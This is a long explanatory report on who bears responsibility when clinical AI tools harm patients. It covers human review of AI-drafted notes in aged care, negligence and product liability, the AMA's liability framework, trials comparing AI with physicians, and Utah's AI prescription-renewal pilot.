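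The article may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing them from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The July law made this kind of change only for machinery. But the European Parliament's public health committee has since backed a version that largely keeps the proposal for medical devices, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. If that version becomes law, European patients will depend more on medical-device law and professional codes for human oversight.

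### Why regulators prefer this position

Letting AI draft and advise keeps benefits that a ban gives up. When software suggests a diagnosis the doctor hadn't considered, the doctor can order a test to confirm it, or ignore it if it makes no sense for the patient. The tool's error affects a case only if the reviewer misses it. If a tool were wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers missed a quarter of its errors, 1.25% of cases would go wrong. The real figure depends on how often clinicians notice AI errors and how often they overrule the tool when it is right.

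The position also fits the codes practitioners already follow. Doctors have long answered for how they use a laboratory result or a colleague's note, so regulators can extend the same duty to AI without a new statute. They can also avoid some of the strict position's difficulty in defining clinical judgement. Under Ahpra's rule, it matters less whether a summary or a therapy note counts as clinical judgement, because the duty covers any output the practitioner uses in providing care.

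Patients also get an identifiable person to question. Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said that patients want to know when clinicians use AI, want it to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want clear accountability (reported in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). In the invented case, the resident's daughter could ask the nurse what she knew when she signed the note, which the developer's help desk could not tell her.

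This is a good case, and it probably justifies the position for a doctor who uses AI in an ordinary consultation. But a clinician's name on a note does not mean that the clinician checked it. Parsons and Rodman's condition that the clinician must still reason about the decision applies here too, and the clinician needs the means to do so.

### What the check requires of the person doing it

A family doctor with an AI scribe is well placed to meet these rules because the doctor hears and examines the patient, then reads the draft a few minutes later, while the conversation is still fresh. In a residential home, the person who sees the resident is often not the person who checks the draft. In the invented case, the care worker saw the resident and used the tool, and the nurse signed the note without having done either.

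Reviewers first need time. Suppose a provider asks the only night nurse in an 80-resident home to approve an AI-drafted note for each resident. At two minutes a note, she would spend 2 hours and 40 minutes reading instead of seeing residents. The Australian guide tells clinicians always to review AI outputs, which she may be unable to do properly. New Zealand's wording for doctors would be easier to meet, since less checking is "reasonably practicable" on a busy night. But residents' notes would then get the weakest check when the home was shortest of staff.

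Nurses sometimes lack the competence to check AI's advice, and care workers lack it much more often. A registered nurse can assess a resident after a fall, but she may not be able to judge software's advice about changing a heart medicine. Care workers generally aren't trained to do either. Ahpra does not register them, so its guidance on AI does not apply to them, although aged-care rules on conduct do.

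Some care workers use AI for clinical questions. The University of Oxford's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* drew on interviews with care workers and discussions with others in British social care. Many care workers had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure about policies and had other systems to help them. But the researchers often heard of people using it to look up what might be causing someone's symptoms. Many people worried that they didn't fully understand its limits. The work doesn't measure how common any of this is, but it shows that the person using the tool may have no clinical qualification.

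The same publication gives the example of asking a chatbot how to help someone get up after a fall. The chatbot may suggest a method that sounds reasonable but isn't the safest. A care worker with a resident on the bathroom floor might act on the answer before any clinician could check it. A provider could forbid that use and tell the worker to call the nurse, which is the right rule if the nurse can come quickly.

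A check also needs information that did not come from the tool. The nurse in the invented case could have seen the resident, asked the care worker, or listened to the original dictation if the software had kept it. Earlier notes would have been less useful if the same software had drafted them. A doctor on site could offer a second opinion, but at night the nurse would have to phone one, who would rely on her description. If she read the draft aloud, the doctor would be no better informed than she was.

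The reviewer must also be able to disagree with the tool and act on that disagreement. The nurse could have ignored the low rating, started the head-injury checks and called an ambulance. But those steps could mean leaving 79 other residents or sending a frail woman on a distressing trip to hospital that might prove unnecessary. A care worker usually has to persuade the nurse first, and it may be harder to argue that a resident "isn't herself" when the provider's own software has rated her low risk. Neither the nurse nor the care worker can withdraw the tool. The Australian guide tells clinicians who doubt the evidence for a tool to reconsider its use in consultation with their organisation, and the GMC tells doctors to raise their concerns.

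Supporters can point out that long before AI, lone nurses were signing notes about events they hadn't seen. A tool that reliably included a question about head injuries could make those notes safer. But a clumsy handwritten note sometimes shows that something is missing, while a fluent draft can hide the gap. The fact that checks were already poor also doesn't make them an adequate safeguard for a new tool.

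Providers could make the clinician's check much more effective by keeping the original dictation next to the draft, paying for an on-call clinician, and requiring head-injury checks after every unwitnessed fall, whatever the software's rating. Some of this would be expensive. LeadingAge told the health department that aged-care providers have limited staff and money for AI, partly because earlier federal incentives for health technology excluded them. In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and care homes but does not approve specific technologies, according to Mills & Reeve's *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026). A small home may therefore have to judge a product largely by itself.

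The night nurse doesn't control the budget, the roster or the choice of software. Research by the indemnity organisation MDDUS found a similar concern among British doctors, that poorly implemented tools could leave clinicians responsible for errors in AI outputs (described in Nazem, 2026, *AI in the NHS must support doctors*).

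## Who owes the duty of care, and the case for sharing it with employers and developers

Supporters of the third position want the organisations that build, buy and deploy an AI tool to share the duty of care with the clinician who signs. To some extent they already do, since a nurse, her employer and a software company can all be liable for the same injury, each for a different reason. But a claimant usually has an easier case against the nurse, because the evidence against her is mostly in the resident's file, while the evidence against the company is in its own records.

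### The four steps of a negligence claim

Most compensation claims over poor care are negligence claims. The claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. These requirements are much the same in Australia, Britain and the United States.

There is rarely any dispute that the people looking after a patient owe her a duty of care. In the invented case of the fall, the care worker, the nurse and the provider had all taken on the woman's care, while the developer had never heard of her. But since the 1930s British and Australian courts have held that manufacturers owe a duty to people whom their products could foreseeably injure, and a company that sells software for writing notes about frail residents can foresee that a bad note might lead to one of them being harmed.

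A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. Under the Civil Liability Act 2002 in New South Wales, courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. Walking down a corridor to look at a resident is a small burden compared with the risk of missing a brain injury. The Act gives professionals a defence if their peers widely accept what they did as competent practice, and English law has a similar defence. The nurse would need other nurses to testify that signing off an unwitnessed fall without visiting the resident is competent practice, and few would do so.

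Causation is often the hardest step. The woman would need medical evidence that, more likely than not, repeated checks would have revealed the bleeding during the night and earlier treatment would have left her better off. If the experts agreed that prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of recovery, an Australian court would award her nothing for losing that chance, because the High Court rejected such claims in *Tabet v Gett* (2010). Some US states allow them.

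Damage means the injury, pain and the cost of further care. A woman of 84 usually has no lost earnings to claim, so her case is worth less than that of a 40-year-old with the same injury. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, slides from a US provider of malpractice insurance for nurses, lists the patient's "attractiveness to plaintiff's attorneys" among the factors that affect whether anyone obtains redress. Lawyers paid a share of the award have a reason to turn away residents like her. Liability is therefore a weaker safeguard in aged care than in hospitals that treat younger people, whoever is liable.

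| Who | What they owed the woman | What she would have to prove | Main difficulty for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker | To get help and pass on what they knew | That a reasonable care worker would have told the nurse about the basin in person | The worker did mention it, in the dictation |
| Nurse | To assess her, or find out enough to decide that she didn't need assessing | That a reasonable nurse would have gone to the room or asked about her head | Showing that earlier checks would have changed the outcome |
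| Provider | A reasonably safe system, including staffing, training and a suitable tool | That managers knew, or should have known, that the tool left things out or that one nurse couldn't check its notes | Obtaining records of purchasing, testing and staffing |
| Developer | Reasonable care in design, testing and warnings | That reasonable testing would have caught the fault, and that the nurse would have acted on a complete note | Obtaining test results; answering the argument that the nurse should have checked |

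If the nurse had signed the note without reading it, a complete note would have made no difference, so the claim against the developer would fail on causation even if its software was faulty. In the invented case she did read the note, and a court could find that both the missing sentence and her failure to visit the room caused the harm. In Australia, the woman could then recover the full amount from any liable party, and that party could ask the court to make the others contribute.

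### What the employer owes

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. The woman could sue the provider for the nurse's mistake without proving that a manager did anything wrong. But homes often fill night shifts through agencies, and in *Bird v DP* (2024) Australia's High Court declined to extend vicarious liability beyond employment. If an agency employs the nurse, the vicarious liability claim may be against the agency, which didn't choose the software or set staffing levels.

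The provider also owes residents a duty of its own to run a reasonably safe system of care. A claimant can rely on that duty even if no individual employee was careless. She might argue that the provider bought the tool without trying it on dictated accounts of falls, or had no rule requiring head-injury checks after a fall nobody saw. Earlier staff complaints that the tool dropped details would be strong evidence, because a provider that had received them could hardly say the risk was unforeseeable. Hospitals owe a similar duty, and many US courts call a breach of it corporate negligence.

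Those arguments depend on records. Yusuf Yeşil, a doctor who founded a health AI company, writes in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits* (2026) that clinical AI tools routinely read patient records through shared accounts, which hide who was using them. An organisation using such accounts may be unable to show whether an error came from the software, the way staff connected it, or a clinician's misuse. Yeşil sells services in this field, but the point is sound. If the provider in the invented case had deleted the dictation, nobody could prove that the care worker had mentioned the basin.

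Australian aged-care providers have statutory duties too. The Aged Care Act 2024, in force since November 1, 2025, requires a registered provider to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its conduct does not harm the health and safety of the people it cares for, whether at home or in residential care. Directors and senior managers have a separate duty to exercise due diligence to ensure that the provider complies. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission can seek civil penalties in court for serious breaches, and courts can order compensation for some serious injuries and illnesses that result from a breach.

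Under the "reasonably practicable" standard, some complaints about the fall are stronger than others. A rule requiring head-injury checks would have cost the provider very little, while a second night nurse would have cost a lot. The Act generally requires only that a residential home have a registered nurse on site at all times, so one nurse for the whole building can be lawful. But meeting that minimum doesn't show that the nurse had time to check every AI-drafted note, and a provider that adds this work to her shift should have to explain how she was supposed to do it.

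### When the developer is liable

A claimant suing a developer in negligence has to prove that the developer's staff were careless, which an outsider can rarely do. Under product liability law, liability depends instead on whether the product was defective. The Australian Consumer Law makes manufacturers liable for injuries from goods that are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and its definition of goods includes software. It is less clear whether a tool that runs on the developer's own servers, for a monthly fee, counts as goods or as a service.

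The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive. Injured people in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because they can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company.

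Under the new rules, a claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it. The company can then try to disprove it.
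- The company remains responsible for updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
- A contract cannot exclude or limit the company's liability to the injured person.

If the fall had happened in an EU country with a tool sold under these rules, the woman's lawyers could ask how the company had tested it on accounts of falls. They would argue that software for care notes is defective if it leaves out a possible blow to the head. The company might reply that its instructions told nurses to check every draft. That defence would be weakened because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a company can foresee that a lone night nurse will skim. The nurse's failure to visit the room would not reduce the company's liability to the woman, since the directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable when someone else's mistake contributed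 to the harm.

American claimants face other obstacles. In many states, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the clinician. Federal law also blocks many state claims over devices that went through the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding form of approval, although most AI devices go through a less demanding process. Contracts can also protect developers. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), Bettelheim reported an Alabama case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The patient died, but the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. European lawmakers have barred companies from using contracts in this way against an injured person.

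Few courts have decided who pays when medical AI injures someone. For their 2024 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University had to draw on more than 800 cases about AI and ordinary software, many from outside health care. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on Britain and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable. Ordinary product liability law can still apply to AI, so a commentator quoted in Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* overstates the case in saying that no doctrine or precedent assigns any responsibility to developers. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are now concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. But that trend concerns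 AI in general and may not apply to tools that leave the final decision to a clinician.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Clinicians can face legal risk whether they follow AI advice or reject it. Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan and colleagues examined both possibilities in a *JAMA* analysis described by HealthExec. A doctor who follows AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment risks a lawsuit if the patient is harmed. A doctor who rejects AI advice that matches established guidelines, perhaps to suit a particular patient, also runs a higher risk. They expected courts to accept reliance on AI as an excuse for departing from standard care well before holding doctors liable for ignoring AI advice.

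The nurse in the invented case followed wrong advice, and the software's low-risk rating would be a poor defence because she had a simple way to check. Suppose instead that the software had rated the woman high risk and the nurse, after seeing her, had decided to let her sleep. If the woman then deteriorated, her lawyers could show the court a timestamped warning. The nurse's decision might have been reasonable given what she saw, but the warning would make it look much worse.

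In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice. They gave a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less liable than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly protect physicians.

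In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that people judged a radiologist more harshly for the same mistake if the radiologist had disagreed with AI. They asked more than 1,300 US adults to consider a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if AI had missed it too. The figures for the cancer case were about 79% and 64%. Participants were more lenient about the missed brain bleed when they learned how often the software raised false alarms, so a clinician's defence may depend on error rates that only the developer or hospital can supply.

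Participants in these experiments read short summaries and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. In Australia and England, judges normally decide negligence claims. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines legal systems where court-appointed experts decide liability. These experts could judge differently from jurors because they are more likely to know that a good clinician sometimes has reason to overrule software.

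If clinicians believe that jurors punish them for disagreeing with AI, they have a reason to accept its advice against their own judgement. That undermines the second position, which relies on the clinician as an independent check. The incentive could grow as AI becomes normal, because the standard of care follows what reasonable professionals do. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that this standard will come to include AI. A psychiatrist writing for the physicians' site KevinMD (2026) argues that good practice increasingly includes overseeing AI. Doctors could then be at fault for not using a tool, or for using it without supervising it well enough.

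### Why clinicians may take blame for other people's decisions

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2016 working paper, later published as *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Her examples included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on operators' errors, although the systems' design had made those errors more likely.

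Tom Lawton, an intensive-care doctor, and colleagues applied a related idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). A liability sink absorbs legal liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. Lawton and his colleagues argued that the usual arrangement, in which AI recommends and a doctor decides, can reduce the doctor to a "sense check" while leaving them legally responsible for a recommendation when they neither understand nor control how the software reached it. Elish's term covers moral blame as well as legal liability, so it also fits a nurse whose employer pays the compensation but who loses her colleagues' trust or faces her professional board.

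The main argument for sharing the duty is that employers and developers control things the nurse doesn't. The nurse in the invented case chose neither the tool nor the staffing, and she couldn't have found the fault by inspecting the software. A large claim against her might encourage other nurses to read more carefully, but it wouldn't fix the software. The developer can fix it for every home at once, and the provider can stop using it. In some government assessments of older people, staff can't change what the algorithm decides.

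Christopher Myers of the Carey Business School at Johns Hopkins University made a similar point about doctors. He told Medical Economics that expecting them to understand and apply AI perfectly by themselves is "like expecting pilots to design their own aircraft — while they're flying it." He and his co-authors want health organisations to provide training and feedback so that doctors learn when to trust a tool, and they want legislatures to clarify who is responsible when it contributes to harm. US rules have sometimes placed the burden on doctors instead. A federal rule against discrimination requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the American Medical Association (AMA), which opposed it. A doctor in a small practice doesn't have the data to discover that a tool works less well for Black patients than for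 white ones.

Radiologists, who have used AI longer than most doctors, are split over legal responsibility when AI leads to a bad outcome. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### The American Medical Association's framework

The AMA, the largest US physicians' group, published a framework for liability on October 29, 2026. It had held for years that developers are "in the best position to manage issues of liability" from system failure or misdiagnosis, as MedTech Dive reported when the group adopted that policy. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all liability on the end user "seems misguided". *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new framework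 assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and also the health-care organisations that deploy AI. The AMA presents it as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

Physicians argue that they should not be responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In November 2026 the AMA followed the framework with a call for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. One of its examples, reported by Bettelheim, is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to verify what information the software used.

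Developers would bear more of the cost. The AMA wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Without insurance, an injured patient would gain little by suing a start-up that has no money. According to Yeşil, human oversight also cannot make up for inadequate design or missing evidence under the framework. This contradicts the developers' usual defence that a clinician was supposed to catch the error.

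Hospitals and other organisations that deploy AI would be responsible for how they use and monitor it. In its November policy, the AMA went further and asked that hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors be responsible for harmful errors when they require clinicians to use a specific product. Under that principle, if the aged-care provider had told staff to write all their notes with the tool, much of the liability for the fall would move to the provider.

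*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A hospital or medical practice that agrees to indemnify a vendor may have to cover compensation for the vendor's own mistake. Other vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of use. The psychiatrist writing for KevinMD argued that such disclaimers worked for scheduling software but not for software that "writes a suicide risk assessment". NSO advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification by the developer, adequate insurance, information for monitoring, and exemption from the disclaimers. A large hospital network may get those terms, but a home with 80 residents probably has to accept the standard contract.

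This is a sensible division, but the phrase "as intended" could undo much of it. A vendor can state that its product is intended for use only with full review by a qualified clinician. A nurse who has no time for a full review is then not using it as intended and loses the protection, in the same conditions where the AMA says oversight can't compensate for bad design. A better rule would depend on whether the review the vendor required was realistic where it sold the product.

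The AMA also speaks for physicians, but the staff most exposed in a residential home at night are nurses and care workers. A law that protected only doctors would leave them in the position the AMA complains about. Each group tends to propose that someone else take on the burden. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

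### Objections to sharing

Critics worry that if everyone shares responsibility, nobody will take it. To prevent this, Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities at each stage of a tool's life, from design and purchase to monitoring and correction, with arrangements for investigating incidents and telling patients. Agyei notes that the law does not currently impose all of these duties. The proposal would work only if the tasks were specific. "The provider will monitor performance" is too vague. A specific version would have a named manager compare 50 drafts a month with the original dictation and report the omissions.

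Shared liability doesn't have to leave the injured person worse off if the law lets her recover everything from one defendant and the defendants can argue over their shares afterwards. Shielding clinicians from liability is riskier because it removes a defendant. Unless the legislature ensures that someone else is liable and insured, a resident could lose her claim against the nurse and be unable to prove one against the developer. Sharing liability might also affect how carefully clinicians check the AI's output. One trial examined this by varying how responsibility was divided between doctors and developers.

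Developers object that they can't control what happens after the sale. A hospital may set the threshold for an alert, connect the tool to incomplete records or use it on patients unlike those in its tests. A tool can also perform poorly at a particular hospital. The Epic Sepsis Model warns US hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that, at the University of Michigan, it missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis at the alert threshold they studied. The developer couldn't have run that test without the hospital's data.

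That objection supports dividing responsibility by control, with the developer liable for design and updates and the provider for local settings and staffing. The EU directive partly does this by extending a manufacturer's liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. But most aged-care homes lack the statisticians a university hospital has to test a model. Making a small home responsible for local testing would be fair only if a regulator, an industry body or the developer gave it a practical way to do it.

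Wider liability could also keep useful tools off the market. Developers would pass the cost of insurance on to buyers, and some might avoid frail patients, whose injuries are common and hard to trace to one cause. Aged care has less money to spend than hospitals, so it could lose products first. Yet at least one company, IDx, accepted liability for an autonomous tool and still brought it to market. Its software diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review, and its founder, Michael Abramoff, said "We see liability as essential" in AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*. IDx's risk was fairly predictable because the software looks for one disease in one kind of image. A tool that turns anything a care worker might dictate into a clinical note can fail in many more ways, so its developer's liability would be much harder to price.

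## The case for letting AI take some clinical decisions alone

Supporters of the most permissive position would let software take some clinical decisions alone, within set limits, if it is at least as safe as the care patients would otherwise get. They mostly have narrow, repetitive decisions in mind, and their case is strongest where the alternative is a long wait or no care. Doctors already delegate some decisions in this way. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval, because the patient could die before a cardiologist responded.

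Tom Lawton, who defends this position with Jia and other colleagues, also warned that doctors could become liability sinks for AI. If a doctor adds little to a recommendation but takes the blame when it is wrong, one remedy is to stop asking for the doctor's signature where the tool is reliable, and make the organisation behind the tool liable instead.

### AI alone and AI with a clinician

Rules that require a clinician to check an AI's decision are based on the assumption that the check improves the result. In a 2024 trial that cast doubt on this, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial is now dated, since newer models are much stronger and about a third of the participants had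 never used generative AI before.

Goh and colleagues followed it with a trial of patient management rather than diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Among 92 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians using it.

A third trial tested whether a better-designed tool would help physicians more. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the diagnostic cases and scoring from 2024 with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The co-authors include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Adam Rodman, who together with Parsons argues that doctors must keep responsibility for management. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases and used a customised GPT-4 that showed its analysis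 beside theirs, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other answered first and could then revise. The graders didn't know whether a physician or the AI had written an answer.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician, then AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion, then physician | 85% |
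| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both groups of physicians who used AI did significantly better than physicians who didn't. The gap between AI alone and physicians using AI was small enough to be chance, so adding a physician to AI made no measurable difference. But the AI-alone score came from only 30 answers, so physicians may still add a modest benefit that the trial couldn't detect. The average score could also stay the same if a physician removed a few dangerous errors and introduced several harmless ones.

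When physicians answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The physician's answer also influenced the AI, even when the AI was instructed to disregard it. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore get the AI's opinion before showing it the doctor's.

### Cases that somebody has already summarised

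All three trials used vignettes, written cases in which somebody has already done much of the clinical work. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians have to take a history, examine the patient and choose tests, which their trial did not assess. In the invented case of the fall, a vignette would have had to mention the basin, and almost any doctor or chatbot would then have thought of a head injury.

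Patients often leave out important information. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 British adults and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. LLMs given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods. Those using the models often gave them incomplete information, or missed the right answer when a model suggested it.

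Supporters reply that software can learn to ask better questions. Google researchers tested this with AMIE, a chatbot designed to take a medical history, in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. Actors playing patients typed to either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors across 159 scenarios, and AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The result supports using AI with patients who can type and know their own history. It is weaker support for using AI with a resident with dementia, who may need someone else to notice that she is eating less.

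Some of the best evidence from real patients comes from imaging, where the software receives the same picture as the doctor. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. This reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than with the usual two readers. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports letting AI decide which mammograms need a second reader, but not letting it make the diagnosis.

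### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices any change in vision. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx's software to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

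The software doesn't treat anyone, and its original authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. It excluded pregnant women and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters. A specialist takes over if the result is positive or the photographs are too poor to read. IDx accepted liability for how the software performs, while the clinic remains responsible for using it on the right patients and arranging referrals.

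In the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. That miss rate compares poorly with a careful specialist's, but many patients never see a specialist. Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or to a normal referral. Everyone in the AI group had an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the others. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist.

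Suppose 100 people have the disease. If only 22 go to a specialist, the specialist can find at most 22 cases. If the software examines all 100, it flags 87, and about 56 of them reach a specialist. These figures come from different age groups, so combining them gives only a rough illustration. It shows how a tool less accurate than a specialist can still find more disease, and why the benefit depends on having specialists to treat the people it identifies.

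The same argument applies to a residential home whose residents struggle to travel to an eye clinic. But cataracts can make photographs unreadable, and some residents can't hold still for them. The software also checks only for diabetic eye disease, so a clear result doesn't rule out glaucoma or macular degeneration, which are common in old age. A home that stopped arranging full eye examinations could therefore leave residents worse off.

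### Utah's prescription renewals

Prescription renewals are harder to delegate safely because the decision covers many drugs and depends on what the patient reports. In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot that lets a chatbot from Doctronic renew prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The chatbot checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

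The software may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. It must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the dose on record has changed or the case is too complex, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. The original list of 192 drugs included donepezil and memantine, which doctors prescribe for dementia. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it includes spironolactone, which normally calls for checks of potassium and kidney function.

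The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level on Liu and Liu's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it | A3 |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A3 |

Fortune (2026) announced the launch of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah with the words "no doctor required", but about seven months later the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A doctor had to approve every renewal in that phase, so the early results come from renewals checked by a doctor. Fierce Healthcare also reports that only 10% of cases will be checked in phase two, which would be much weaker than the full review in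 the agreement.

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The software referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

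These results are encouraging but limited. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell, the physician wouldn't know about it either. The standard behind the 97% figure was also lenient, since one approval out of two was enough. Utah set a stricter test for its second pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement in phase one and more than 99% in phase two, so Doctronic's 97% would not meet the requirement for either phase.

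There is even less information on outcomes. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. An outside evaluation has since begun, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for its medical board.

The legal arrangements separate liability from professional accountability. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, injured patients keep all their legal claims against Doctronic, which says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap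 for renewals. The state has agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided they don't deal with the patient directly. So after phase one, a patient could sue the company, but possibly no professional would have to explain the renewal to a licensing board.

### Access to care in Utah

The state's main argument is about access. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and patients who run out of tablets may stop taking them. In ordinary practice, a covering doctor may approve a queue of renewal requests with little review of each, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. Doctronic argues that renewing an unchanged blood pressure prescription "doesn't require much clinical judgement" (quoted in Medical Economics, 2026).

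Eleven of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter (2026) asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after the launch. They argued that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a fair defence of phase one, but it didn't answer the board's objection to the later phases.

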